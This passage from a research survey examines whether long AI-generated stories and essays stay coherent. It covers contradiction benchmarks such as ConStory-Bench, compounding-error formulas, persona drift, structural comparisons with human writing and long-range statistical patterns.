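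Wan and Chen used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to check stories of about 10,000 words that GPT-5.6 Luna had written in one go. They counted 5.4 types of reported error per 10,000 words, 48 times GPT-5's score in the original benchmark, which used a different judge. Counting every reported contradiction separately gave 8.0 per 10,000 words.

GPT-5.6 Luna is newer than GPT-5, so it is unlikely to be 48 times less consistent. Most of the difference must come from the judge and its instructions. In a test on 20 stories by another model, explicitly telling the judge that every chapter was in scope nearly tripled the number of errors it reported. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also reports too many errors. When Wan and Chen inserted 24 pairs of statements that were consistent with each other, it reported some type of error in 79% of cases, mostly a change of style caused by the insertion. When they inserted real contradictions,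 it listed each one under about four error types on average.

The true rate probably lies between the two sets of figures, since o4-mini missed almost half of the planted errors and DeepSeek-V4-Pro counts some errors several times. CED is therefore useful for comparing models scored by the same judge, but it doesn't reliably estimate how many contradictions a reader would find.

### The compounding-error argument

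Even a low error rate adds up over a long text. At a debate at New York University in March 2023, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, presented a slide entitled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (Autoregressive models predict each token from the ones before it.) Suppose that each token has a probability e of being a mistake. The probability that a text of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

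If each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a text of 100 tokens is entirely correct 37% of the time and a text of 1,000 tokens 0.004% of the time.

This formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, and that the model never recovers from one, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) state in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes a version of the same argument and also assumes that later tokens can't undo an earlier error.

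The formula also sets a very strict standard, since a novel in which a minor character's eyes change colour counts as incorrect. It doesn't give a value for e, either. At about 1.3 tokens per word, GPT-5's CED of 0.113 means one detected error in roughly 115,000 tokens. Sinha and colleagues solve the formula for length. If the assumptions hold, a model can complete ln(chance) ÷ ln(1 − e) steps with a given chance of success. For a 50% chance, that is 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 693 steps at 0.1%, so a small gain in accuracy per step can allow much longer tasks.

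At a constant error rate, the number of errors grows in proportion to length. This is roughly what Li and colleagues found in ConStory-Bench, where longer stories had proportionally more errors. The correlation between length and errors was 0.97 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and a weaker 0.48 for Sonnet 4.5. Linear growth doesn't refute LeCun's formula. When errors accumulate at a constant rate, the chance of having none at all falls exponentially:

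P(no detected error) = exp(−CED × words ÷ 10,000)

For a 90,000-word novel by GPT-5, the probability that the checker would find no errors is exp(−0.113 × 9), or about 0.36, based on the model's CED. For Sonnet 4.5, it is exp(−0.520 × 9), or about 0.01. On average, the checker would find one error in GPT-5's novel and between four and five in Sonnet's. If the rates are calculated as total errors divided by total words, the probabilities become 0.41 and 0.02. These numbers extrapolate to ten times the length that Li and colleagues tested. They also leave out contradictions that the checker misses and include its false alarms.

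A novel with five small contradictions can still be coherent, so a constant error rate is not much of a problem for long texts. The critics' case would be much stronger if errors became more frequent as the text went on.

### Key tokens and recovery

*Beyond Exponential Decay*, a 2025 reply to LeCun's argument, rejects the assumption that every token is equally risky. In its formula, a text has k key tokens with a substantial error rate, while the other n − k tokens are almost determined by grammar and context:

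P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_other)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose a text of 10,000 tokens has 100 key tokens with a 1% error rate, and the rest are always right. The whole text is then correct 37% of the time. If all 10,000 tokens had that error rate, the chance would be practically zero. But limiting errors to key tokens helps with long texts only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. A novel keeps introducing people, places and dates, and each later mention is a chance to get one wrong. If the number of key tokens grows in proportion to the text's length, the chance that the whole text is correct still falls exponentially, only more slowly.

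Allowing for recovery changes the result more. *Faith and Fate* (2023), which examines multi-step problems, assumes that a model makes a new mistake with probability ε at each step and returns from a wrong state to the right one with probability at most c. Over many steps, the chance of being right then has an upper limit of

c ÷ (c + ε)

Without recovery, c is zero and so is the limit, as in LeCun's argument. If ε is 1% and c is 9%, the limit is 90%, however long the problem is.

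A model that notices a mistake in a math problem can still end with the right answer, but a mistake in a story stays in the text unless the model can go back and edit it. The model may be able to explain the mistake away, for example by revealing that a character lied about having a brother. More often, recovery would mean returning to the original version of the fact, or at least making no further errors because of the first one.

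### When one error leads to another

An error can also make later errors more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) has a simple formula for this. The chance of an error at step t is a basic rate q plus a constant c for every error expected so far, which works out to

qₜ ≈ q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹

(This c measures harm from earlier errors, not recovery.) If c is zero, the rate stays constant. If c is positive, it grows exponentially, at least until the predicted probability approaches one. The paper doesn't fit the formula to data, but it shows why short tests can mislead. Take a step to be 1,000 words and start from GPT-5's rate of 0.0113 errors per step:

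| c | Expected errors in 9,000 words | Expected errors in 90,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 0.02 | 0.11 | 2.8 |
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 18 |

The three cases are almost impossible to tell apart within 9,000 words. The roughly linear growth of errors in ConStory-Bench therefore rules out fast multiplication, but errors could still multiply slowly and ruin a novel.

There is good evidence that one error can lead to others in question answering and arithmetic. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then justified it with false claims. For instance, a model that wrongly says a number isn't prime may then invent factors for it. When shown these false claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The models could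 therefore have avoided many of these claims if they hadn't already given a wrong answer.

*Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) found a similar effect in multiplication. The models predicted the last digit of a product more accurately when the digits before it were correct, even though that digit depends only on the last digits of the two factors. One explanation in the paper is that after producing wrong digits, a model continues as if its task were to write a wrong answer.

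Sinha and colleagues tested how errors build up over a long task by giving models a list that assigned a number to each of a set of five-letter words. In each turn, they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Qwen3-32B got the first turn right almost every time, but by turn 15, fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

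To test whether length alone caused this, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with answers that contained a chosen share of errors. They scored each addition separately, so a wrong total from the previous turn didn't count against the model. The largest models were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they did worse the more errors it contained. Larger models handled length better than smaller ones, but errors in their earlier answers did not affect them any less.

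Reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, even when every earlier answer was wrong. But Sinha and colleagues noticed that these models didn't refer to their earlier answers when they reasoned about a new turn. A model can do that with a sum, because it can recalculate the total from the list, but a model writing a novel needs the earlier chapters because they are the only record of details such as which character has a brother.

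ConStory-Bench doesn't settle whether reasoning helps in stories. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B had a CED of 0.559, compared with 1.447 for the ordinary version. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did worse than DeepSeek-V3 (3.419 compared with 2.422), but both wrote very short stories.

### Stories of up to 100,000 words

Wan and Chen provide the most direct test of whether contradictions multiply with length in fiction. They first had their judge read whole stories, and it reported an average of 3.7 contradictions in stories of 20,000 words and 9.3 in stories of 100,000, so the number reported per word fell by half. Wan and Chen attribute the fall to the judge, which can't list every error in such a long text. They therefore had it check roughly the last 10,000 words against everything before them and report only the errors in those last words.

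Two programs wrote the stories chapter by chapter from an outline. One gave the model a summary of the story so far, and the other gave it a structured record of characters, events and open plot threads, along with tools for looking up earlier chapters. The table shows reported contradictions per 10,000 words:

| Model and type of memory | 10,000 words | 20,000 words | 50,000 words | 100,000 words |
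|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | 9.2 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, record | 6.4 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, record | 6.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.2 |

The density rose most between 10,000 and 20,000 words, and the way it was measured may explain much of that increase. The judge checks only the end of the longer stories but every chapter of the shortest ones, including the first chapters, which have little earlier text to contradict. From 20,000 to 100,000 words, the density rose by 4% and 8% with summaries and fell with the structured record. If c were 0.05 per 1,000 words, as in the last row of the earlier table, the density would have become about 50 times as high over that range.

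Even the small increase with summaries is partly due to abandoned plot threads, which the judge counts over the whole story. Excluding those threads, GPT-5.6 Luna's rate with summaries falls slightly, from 7.8 at 20,000 words to 7.4 at 100,000. Distance between contradictory statements doesn't seem to make the judge miss them. It found all 120 contradictions that Wan and Chen planted, including some whose two statements were about 100,000 words apart. But the planted contradictions were explicit and conspicuous, so the judge may miss subtler ones.

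In these stories, contradictions accumulated at a nearly constant rate. One contradiction shows how an error can persist without multiplying. GPT-5.6 Luna called a priest's superior Bishop Armitage in the first chapter and Bishop Haldane from the fifth chapter on. A wrong detail could spread differently when a model has all its earlier chapters in the context window, which neither program provided by default.

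The rate stayed stable even though the models corrected few of their errors. The program with the structured record let them edit earlier chapters to fix errors, but GPT-5.6 Luna did so only about once per ten 100,000-word stories. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made about two corrections per story of that length, while the judge reported about seven contradictions in the last 10,000 words alone.

### Errors in non-fiction

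ConStory-Bench and the longer tests cover only fiction. For factual answers, researchers usually count claims that outside sources don't support. Making unsupported claims is a different fault from self-contradiction, since a biography can repeat the same wrong birth date throughout. But counting these claims can show whether errors become more frequent as a text goes on.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tested eleven open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Unsupported claims generally became more common towards the end of an answer, and the relative increase tended to be larger in bigger models. On one set of questions, the share of unsupported claims rose by 14% from start to end for the smallest Qwen3 model and by 153% for the largest.

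The paper's figures don't support its broad conclusion that bigger models are less reliable. The share of unsupported claims rose from 63% to about 72% for the smallest model and from 11% to about 28% for the largest. Even after the increase, the largest model's share was much lower than the smallest model's starting share.

Chakrabarti also found that a claim following an unsupported claim was more likely to be unsupported than one following a supported claim. It was 1.08 times as likely in the smallest Qwen3 model and 1.71 times as likely in the 8-billion-parameter model. But neighbouring claims often concern the same obscure subject, so several could be wrong without one causing the next. Restricting the comparison to answers with both kinds of claim reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because one answer can contain both easy and difficult parts.

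An intervention gives better evidence that one unsupported claim leads to another. Chakrabarti adjusted the model's token probabilities only between an unsupported claim and the next claim, which prevented 21% to 60% of the unsupported claims that would have followed. The adjustment used probabilities from a stronger model, so some of the improvement may have come from that model's knowledge rather than from stopping one error from causing another.

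## Do long generated texts keep their topic, tone and structure?

A story with no contradictions can still drift off topic, change tone partway through or reach its climax too early. These faults are harder to count than contradictions because they can't be proved by pointing to two sentences. Researchers therefore reduce texts to a simpler form, such as a table or a tree, and compare generated texts with human ones in that form.

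### Grids, trees and hidden labels

Barzilay and Lapata, in *Modeling Local Coherence* (2008), turn a text into a table called an entity grid. It has a row for each sentence and a column for each person or thing. A cell contains S if the thing is a subject in that sentence, O if it is an object, X if it has some other role, and a dash if it is absent. Different names for the same thing share a column. If something occurs twice in a sentence, only its highest role counts, with subjects above objects and objects above the rest. Take this text:

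> Mara locked the shed. She hid the key under a stone. The key was gone at dawn.

| Sentence | Mara | shed | key | stone | dawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | O | – | – | – |
| 2 | S | – | O | X | – |
| 3 | – | – | S | – | X |

Each step down a column is a transition, so five columns with two steps each give ten transitions. One is S to S, because Mara stays the subject, so its share is 0.1. Another is O to S, for the key. Two are dash to dash, so their share is 0.2. The full list of shares describes the text, and a program can learn from such lists which patterns are typical of coherent texts.

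If the last two sentences change places, Mara's column becomes S, dash, S, and the S-to-S transition disappears. The first two sentences then share no person or thing, and the reader wonders where the key came from. Barzilay and Lapata used such patterns to choose the best order for a set of sentences, to grade the coherence of automatic summaries and to estimate how hard a text is to read.

The grid doesn't record what the sentences claim. If the third sentence were "The key had never existed", the key would still be its subject and the key's column would stay the same. The transitions also cover only neighbouring sentences, so they can't show whether a novel that keeps Mara as its subject for 300 pages has a plot.

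A tree in Rhetorical Structure Theory covers the whole text. Each link between two clauses or larger units has a label, such as cause, contrast or elaboration. Often one unit, the nucleus, carries the main point and the other, the satellite, supports it. In "Mara stayed in because it rained, but Omar went out", a cause relation joins "it rained" to "Mara stayed in". The pair acts as one unit, and a contrast relation joins it to "Omar went out". An argument that gives reasons for its reasons has a deeper tree than a list of separate remarks.

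A third approach labels each part of a text, for example by the type of section in an encyclopedia article, and then checks how typical the sequence of labels is. The set of possible labels is called a latent space ("latent" means hidden) because the labels aren't written in the text.

### Structure in the models of 2022

Deng, Kuleshov and Rush (2022), in *Model Criticism for Long-Form Text Generation*, used this third approach on whole articles by GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two families of base models. A classifier labelled each section of an article by type, such as "background" or "reception". If zₘ is the type of section m, and M is the number of sections, the score of an article is

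exp(−(1/M) ∑ log P(zₘ | zₘ₋₁)), with m running from 1 to M

The probabilities come from human articles. If each of four sections had a probability of 0.5 given the one before, the score would be 2. If the last had a probability of 0.02 instead, the score would be 4.5, so one unlikely transition more than doubles it. The table gives the average scores. Some models were trained on articles with section headings, and others on the same articles without them.

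| Texts | Wikipedia | Medical papers | Other scientific papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.80 | 2.58 | 3.87 |
| GPT-2 small, headings | 4.67 | 2.68 | 6.72 |
| GPT-2 small, no headings | 5.47 | 3.76 | 9.52 |
| GPT-Neo small, headings | 6.48 | 4.17 | 9.01 |
| GPT-Neo small, no headings | 10.22 | 7.92 | 18.64 |

Without headings, all the models ordered their sections less like people do. A common error was repeating a type of section. Headings helped a lot, although they hardly changed how well the models predicted individual words. They also helped when the researchers used only articles short enough for two neighbouring sections to fit in the context window, so the models' small windows don't explain the effect.

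Human annotators judged whether the order of sections in the medical papers made sense, and their ranking of the models matched the one in the table. They gave GPT-2 with headings a score of 0.88, the human papers 0.87 and GPT-2 without headings 0.71. MAUVE, an automatic score that compares generated and human texts using another network's internal states, was almost the same for the two versions of GPT-2.

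An experiment with an artificial language shows how a model can predict words well and still get the order of a text wrong. Deng and colleagues generated sequences of 50 hidden states, each producing a few symbols, and trained a small network on the symbols. The network came close to the best possible score for predicting the next symbol (2.28, where the best was 1.99). But the states in its own output followed each other in the wrong proportions, with a score of 64.8 compared with 44.3 for the real data. A simpler model with the right structure built in came closer to the real data, at 47.2.

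The models of 2022 also had trouble with coreference, the way different expressions refer to the same person. Researchers reduced articles about films to their chains of names and pronouns and scored how unusual the chains were. Human articles scored 6.26, GPT-Neo 6.93 and GPT-2 between 7.22 and 7.64, depending on its size. The generated texts more often used "his" with no man nearby for it to refer to. Other differences were unusual but not wrong, such as repeating a man's name where most writers would use "he".

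The models did best on topic. A human article that mentions poets is more likely to mention publishers than football, and the generated articles combined topics in almost the same way. On Wikipedia, human texts scored 124.7 and GPT-2's scored 123.3, while texts by a GPT-2 model trained on medical papers scored 140.1. However, this measure ignores word order, so an article would get the same score if its paragraphs were shuffled. The result shows that the models chose topics that belong together, but it doesn't show whether they moved sensibly from one to the next.

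Increasing GPT-2's size from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters improved word prediction but not section order or coreference. Deng and colleagues noted that much larger models might behave differently, and they tested no instruction-tuned models. They also sampled from the full distribution, including improbable tokens, which makes it harder for a long text to hold together.

### From loose structure to rigid structure

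Later comparisons find fewer signs of disorder. In *Threads of Subtlety*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) counted small recurring pieces of rhetorical trees in human and generated texts from several genres. A classifier given only these counts told the two groups apart with an F1 score of 0.58, little better than guessing. Adding the counts to a classifier that already used the texts' words raised its score from 0.90 to 0.93, and from 0.74 to 0.82 on unfamiliar kinds of text from unfamiliar models.

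Most of those texts were short, so Kim and colleagues also took 20 human stories and had a model fill gaps of one, three or five paragraphs. As the gaps got longer, the generated text had more elaboration, which adds detail to what the text has just said. The human text had more "joint" relations, which place units side by side with equal weight. They also had the model continue stories freely for up to about ten pages, but the program that builds the trees couldn't process texts that long, and it makes mistakes on short ones too.

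*Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) likewise found more elaboration in generated texts, and it found flatter trees overall. *Threads of Subtlety* found more relations of time in the model's paragraphs, while *Beyond the Final Actor* found more in the human texts. The difference may come from genre, since a story has more events to put in order than an essay.

A story arc is the rise and fall of the hero's fortunes over the plot. In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared Wikipedia synopses of recent films with synopses that GPT-4 wrote from the same titles, settings and genres, with the names changed. Sixteen annotators with a background in English or story analysis marked the arc and five turning points in 440 synopses of about 700 words each.

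The first three turning points came at about the same place in the human and GPT-4 plots, but GPT-4 reached the major setback and the climax too early. More than half of its plots followed the "man in a hole" shape, in which a hero gets into trouble and out again. GPT-4 wrote almost no plots that end badly. A steady fall from good fortune to bad made up 14.6% of the human plots and 1.3% of GPT-4's. GPT-4's synopses also had less tension, and the gap widened after the midpoint.

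A rushed climax is a fault of structure, unlike a happy ending, which Tian and colleagues suggest may come from training models to be positive and helpful. A 700-word synopsis is also weak evidence of whether a model can build tension over a whole novel.

*StoryScope*, the comparison of more than 10,000 human stories with versions by five recent models, covers complete stories of about 5,000 words. Its figures describe plots that hold together very tightly:

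| Feature | Generated stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| No subplots | 79% | 57% |
| The hero's own choices resolve the plot | 69% | 46% |
| The narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| Subplots tie in with the main themes | 21% | 42% |

Events also followed more closely from their causes in the generated stories than in the human ones. To test whether this difference was only in the wording, Russell and colleagues had Gemini rewrite the clichés and overblown passages in 278 of its own stories. Their classifier recognised the edited stories almost as well, with an F1 score of 93.9%, compared with 95.5% before the edits.

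*Argument Collapse* (2026) found a similar regularity in generated essays, which tend to open with a thesis, move on to support and end with a proposal. In the human-written *New York Times* essays, a supporting paragraph was followed by another 50.5% of the time and by a proposal 12.3% of the time. In the generated essays, the figures were 36.0% and 29.4%. The models therefore developed their reasons less before recommending something. Asking for more varied essays did not remove the pattern.

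*Saying More Than They Know* (2026) measured how evenly writers spread rhetorical devices over a text, on a scale where 1 is perfectly even. Generated texts averaged 0.75, while two groups of human texts averaged 0.67 and 0.70. People are more likely to save these devices for places where they help the argument. 24% of generated texts ended by leaving their question open, compared with 8% and 3% of texts in the human groups, perhaps because "remains an open question" is an easy phrase to learn.

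These findings are nearly the reverse of what critics of next-word prediction expected. GPT-2 repeated sections and lost track of who "he" was, whereas recent models tend to follow a standard plan too closely. Whether their texts are more coherent than human ones depends on the measure. The generated stories in *StoryScope* would score higher than the human ones on a measure of how closely causes and effects are linked. A 2026 study by Ilinykh and colleagues, described in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), instead gave higher scores to stories with characters who persist throughout and a wide range of relations that the reader has to infer. On stories written for sequences of film images, people had the highest overall score, although the models matched them on some of the five measures.

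### Tone and persona

A text can stay on its subject and still change its tone, but there is little direct evidence about this in long stories. In ConStory-Bench, errors of narration and style were rare in stories by the best models, but its checker found only about a third of the errors of this kind that were planted to test it. In *StoryScope*, the narrator's voice was more uniform in Claude's stories than in those of the other models or the human authors. A more uniform voice drifts less, though a novel with several narrators needs some variety.

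Most research on tone uses conversations. The researchers give a model a persona, such as a sarcastic adviser, and test whether it lasts. *SPASM* (2026) does this by asking the persona the same questions before the conversation and at intervals during it. With r₀ as the first answer and rₜ as the answer at time t, drift is the distance between their embeddings:

Driftₜ = 1 − cos(emb(rₜ), emb(r₀))

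The measure is zero if the two answers' embeddings point in the same direction and grows as the answers diverge in meaning. It doesn't distinguish a persona that has slipped from one that has just learned something during the conversation, so *SPASM* uses questions about concerns, feelings and motives, which shouldn't change much in a short time.

In 2024, Li and colleagues (a different Li from the ConStory-Bench paper) had copies of LLaMA-2-70B talk to each other. The copies' personas drifted significantly within eight rounds, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026). The suggested cause was that the opening instruction takes up a smaller share of the context as the conversation grows, so it receives less attention.

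Newer models still drift over longer conversations. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) followed Gemini 2.5 Flash, a DeepSeek model and a GPT model for 100 turns. Sarcastic personas became less hostile, especially with the DeepSeek and GPT models, and cold personas became warmer with all three. Both personas moved towards the polite, friendly manner that these models have by default.

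How much a model's persona shifts also depends on the subject of the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in a model's internal activity that separates its usual assistant persona from other characters. In conversations of up to 15 turns, models moved only slightly along this direction when helping with writing or code, but much further when a user talked about emotional problems or asked about the model's own awareness.

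Models can drift even in coding if the session is long enough. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations at different points of recorded sessions, some of them more than a thousand steps long. Some models drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly changed. Neither the developer nor the use of reasoning predicted how much a model would drift. Replacing the earlier session with a summary did not reliably restore the model's original manner. But Claude had written the recorded sessions, so the other models were continuing text in Claude's style, and some of the apparent drift may be imitation.

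It isn't clear how far these results apply to a novel. In a conversation, the user's messages can pull the model away from its persona, and the model can return to its default persona in any reply. A novel has no second speaker, and each chapter already written is an example of the intended tone. If a model imitates its context as readily as *ContextEcho* suggests, a consistent first half should make a consistent second half more likely, but an early slip could also persist.

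### Scores for long writing

The first benchmarks for long writing found that quality fell with length. In a review, Li and colleagues report that HelloBench, a 2024 test of long answers, found that coherence declines as texts get longer. Another 2024 test found that models struggled at lengths of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens.

Many models wrote less than the prompt asked for. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo often scored close to zero for length on prompts in the benchmark LongBench-Write that asked for 4,000 to 20,000 words. Training can also make a model write too much. LongWriter-Zero, which was trained to write long texts, produced a median of 10,990 words when the prompt asked for 2,000 to 3,000, according to *POLARIS* (2026). Newer models are better but still unreliable. When Wan and Chen asked for stories of 10,000 words in one go, 74% of GPT-5.6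 Luna's first attempts were within 20% of that length, but only 21% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's were.

The scores for quality vary widely. In each of these tests, a model did the grading:

| Source | Texts | Writers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roush and colleagues | Answers to prompts asking for at least 2,000 words | Nine open models | 90–93% stay coherent and free of loops |
| Roush and colleagues | Fiction forced to run to 16,000 tokens | Ten open models | About 5 out of 10 at the start, 2.5 at the end |
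| *On Stable Long-Form Generation* | Answers to prompts asking for 4,000–20,000 words | Its own specially trained model | 86.8 out of 100 |
| Wan and Chen | Stories of about 10,000 words | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 8.7 out of 10 |
| Wan and Chen | Stories of about 10,000 words | GPT-5.6 Luna | 9.2 out of 10 |

The first two rows come from *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). In both tests, the same judge, gpt-oss-120b, graded separate windows of 1,500 tokens. In the first, the models stopped when they had finished, and an answer passed only if every window that the judge read scored at least 6 for coherence. In the second, the researchers blocked the token that ends a text.

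The forced test shows where in a text the quality falls, and it fell steadily in models of 1 to 120 billion parameters at the default temperature. But a story that reaches its ending after 3,000 tokens must continue for another 13,000 with nothing left to tell, which would also be hard for a human author. The test therefore exaggerates the decline in ordinary long texts, although the prompts and models also differed slightly between the two tests.

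Wan and Chen graded their stories using WritingBench, a benchmark with separate criteria for each writing task. They also graded stories of up to 100,000 words, written chapter by chapter with a structured record of the plot, and reported no noticeable decline in quality with length.

Such grades depend heavily on the judge. LongWriter-Zero scored −27.1 when GPT-5.4 graded its stories with the rubric in *POLARIS*, far worse than its developers had reported on their own benchmarks. Its longer texts were more repetitive.

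A judge's individual comments are easier to check than its overall grade. In *From Personas to Plot* (2026), two model judges commented on generated stories of 20 and 100 pages. The researchers, who had also designed one of the systems being tested, read a sample of the comments and agreed with 85% of those by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 82.5% of those by GPT-5.4 mini. This suggests that most of the reported faults were real, but it doesn't show how many the judges missed.

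### What readers notice

Blind comparisons with human prose mostly use short pieces. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), writers with a graduate degree in creative writing and general readers with a college education compared pairs of excerpts, one by a model and one by an expert writer. They judged the quality of the writing and how well it imitated a given author. The readers preferred the excerpts by models trained on authors' books.

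The excerpts were at most 450 words long. The researchers chose this length partly because an excerpt is enough to judge voice and style, which a writer must sustain throughout a longer work. They also believed that models at the time could not balance plot, theme and coherence over thousands of words without human help.

An excerpt of 450 words is half a percent of a 90,000-word novel. A reader can tell from it whether the sentences are good, but not whether the climax comes too early or a subplot leads nowhere. The reader would also miss most contradictions between distant passages. In ConStory-Bench, conflicting statements about geography were on average about six times the length of such an excerpt apart.

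Some lapses occur within a short passage, where an attentive reader can catch them. Surge AI, which sells evaluations by human experts, describes a character who sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair. In the company's experience, casual readers miss such details and reward impressive-looking prose, so it uses professional writers as judges. Surge AI has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it fits the low scores of human readers who searched for planted errors in ContraDoc and ConStory-Bench.

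Professional writers have also rated generated stories poorly for originality. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Chakrabarty and colleagues in which stories by successful authors passed three to ten times as many tests of creativity as generated stories did. The models in that study are now old, and the tests did not focus on coherence.

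For whole books, the most direct evidence comes from *AutoFiction*, a research platform with 41 AI-generated books in various genres. Readers can review a book and comment on chapters or single paragraphs, and the platform records how long they read. In the first round of feedback, readers liked some of the descriptions and ideas but found that the novels often failed to hold together over long stretches of text. They also complained about repeated ideas, distracting details and weak dialogue.

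Phrase counts don't catch repeated ideas, and a judge that grades one window at a time misses ideas repeated from another window. Readers may also be stricter because they have to finish the book. But people who visit a site for AI fiction know what they are reading and may look for the faults they expect.

*Know Your Author* (2026) tested this kind of bias by showing about 250 readers short stories with a human label, an AI label or no label. The average ratings were 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label, and the differences were not statistically significant. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a half-point penalty. Suspicious readers also need less patience for a short story than for a novel.

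Better evidence is hard to get mainly because long texts take so much time to read. *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (2025), which studies how to grade works of more than 100,000 tokens, avoided this problem by collecting ratings and reviews that online readers had given to 600 newly published novels. These readers chose to read a whole book, but they normally know who wrote it, so their opinions can't replace a blind comparison.

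## Do generated texts show the long-range statistical patterns of human writing?

A program can compute statistics over an entire long novel, which would take a person days to read. Since the 1990s, physicists and linguists have used such statistics to measure how strongly the words in a text depend on words hundreds or thousands of positions away. In many human books, this dependence fades slowly with distance. If it faded quickly in generated texts, that would support the critics who expect language models to write good sentences but not good books.

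### Two ways for dependence to fade

Mutual information measures how much knowing one word helps to predict another word d positions later:

I(d) = ∑ P(a,b) log₂ [P(a,b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))], summed over all pairs of words a and b

Here P(a,b) is the probability that a occurs at some position and b occurs d positions after it. Suppose "whale" and "harpoon" each make up 1% of a text. If the two words were independent, "whale" would be followed exactly 500 words later by "harpoon" at 0.01% of positions. If this happens at 0.02% of positions, the ratio is 2 and its base-2 logarithm is 1, so the pair adds 0.0002 bits to I(500). If every pair occurs as often as expected by chance, I(d) is zero.

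Autocorrelation is a similar measure for sequences of numbers. To apply it to a text, a program can replace each word with an embedding and average the similarity of all pairs of words that are d apart:

C(d) = average of cos(v(i), v(i + d)), over all positions i

Either measure can fall exponentially, like e^(−d/k), or as a power law, like d^(−a). The table compares the two with k = 100 and a = 0.5:

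| Distance in words | Exponential, e^(−d/100) | Power law, d^(−0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 0.03 |

From 10 words to 1,000, the exponential falls about 20,000-fold and the power law only 10-fold.

In a simple Markov source, where each state depends only on the one before, correlations decay exponentially with distance. Suppose every sentence of a story is set indoors or outdoors, and the next sentence keeps the setting with probability 0.9. The correlation between the settings of neighbouring sentences is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and each further sentence multiplies it by 0.8. After 10 sentences it is 0.11, and after 100 it is 0.0000000002. Lin and Tegmark (2016) proved in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics* that, for Markov processes in general, mutual information either falls exponentially or settles at a constant (as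 it does in an endless loop), and never follows a power law.

They also showed how a hierarchy can produce one. A text could grow like a family tree, with one symbol for the whole text producing two symbols for its halves, each of these producing two more, and so on down to the words. Two words d apart typically have their nearest common ancestor about log₂ d levels up, so the path between them through the tree has about 2 log₂ d steps. This gives roughly 7 steps for words 10 apart and 20 for words 1,000 apart. If each step multiplies the correlation by 0.8, as in the indoor and outdoor example, the correlation falls from 0.23 at 10 words to 0.012 at 1,000, a factor of about 19. Over the same range in the Markov chain, it would fall by a factor of about 10⁹⁶.

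Books also have chapters, scenes and paragraphs, so the argument is a plausible explanation for a power law in human writing. But it proves only that some grammars produce power laws, not that this is why English has one.

The proof also leaves open what language models can do. A language model is a Markov process whose state is its whole context window, so exponential decay only has to set in at distances well beyond that window. Lin and Tegmark note that a Markov model with a long enough memory could fit the human curve. They object that its table of probabilities would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe, but a neural network doesn't use such a table.

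### Early neural networks

Lin and Tegmark tested an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a type of language model that was common before today's models. It reads a text one unit at a time and keeps a running memory. They trained it on 100 megabytes of Wikipedia and had it write one megabyte of text, character by character. At short distances, its text had about as much mutual information as Wikipedia, but at long distances it had significantly less. Text from a Markov model based on pairs of characters had less than a fifth as much mutual information as the LSTM's text at distances beyond about five characters.

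However, the Wikipedia file included the site's formatting code, and Lin and Tegmark acknowledged that this code seemed to dominate the long-range part of the curve. Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2017), in *Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?*, repeated the measurement on Shakespeare's complete works and the *Wall Street Journal*. In both, mutual information between characters fell exponentially and levelled off after about 10 characters. They attributed this to the method, because most pairs of symbols are too rare for reliable counts. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) describes the older evidence for a power law between characters as "hints".

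Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii therefore used a different measure. They took the rarest sixteenth of the words, listed the intervals between them, and computed the autocorrelation of that list. Rare words cluster in human texts, so short intervals tend to occur near other short ones. In Shakespeare, the correlation followed a power law up to a distance of 1,000, and in the newspaper up to about 100. In two million characters generated by an LSTM trained on Shakespeare, the correlation was around zero at every distance.

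This was a clear failure, but the network's input was only the last 128 characters, or about 25 words, and it wrote lines such as "what saist i should agge the guest". A neural translation of *Les Misérables* from French into English did keep the pattern. Translation hardly changes the order in which rare words appear, so the network could take the long-range structure from Hugo's original.

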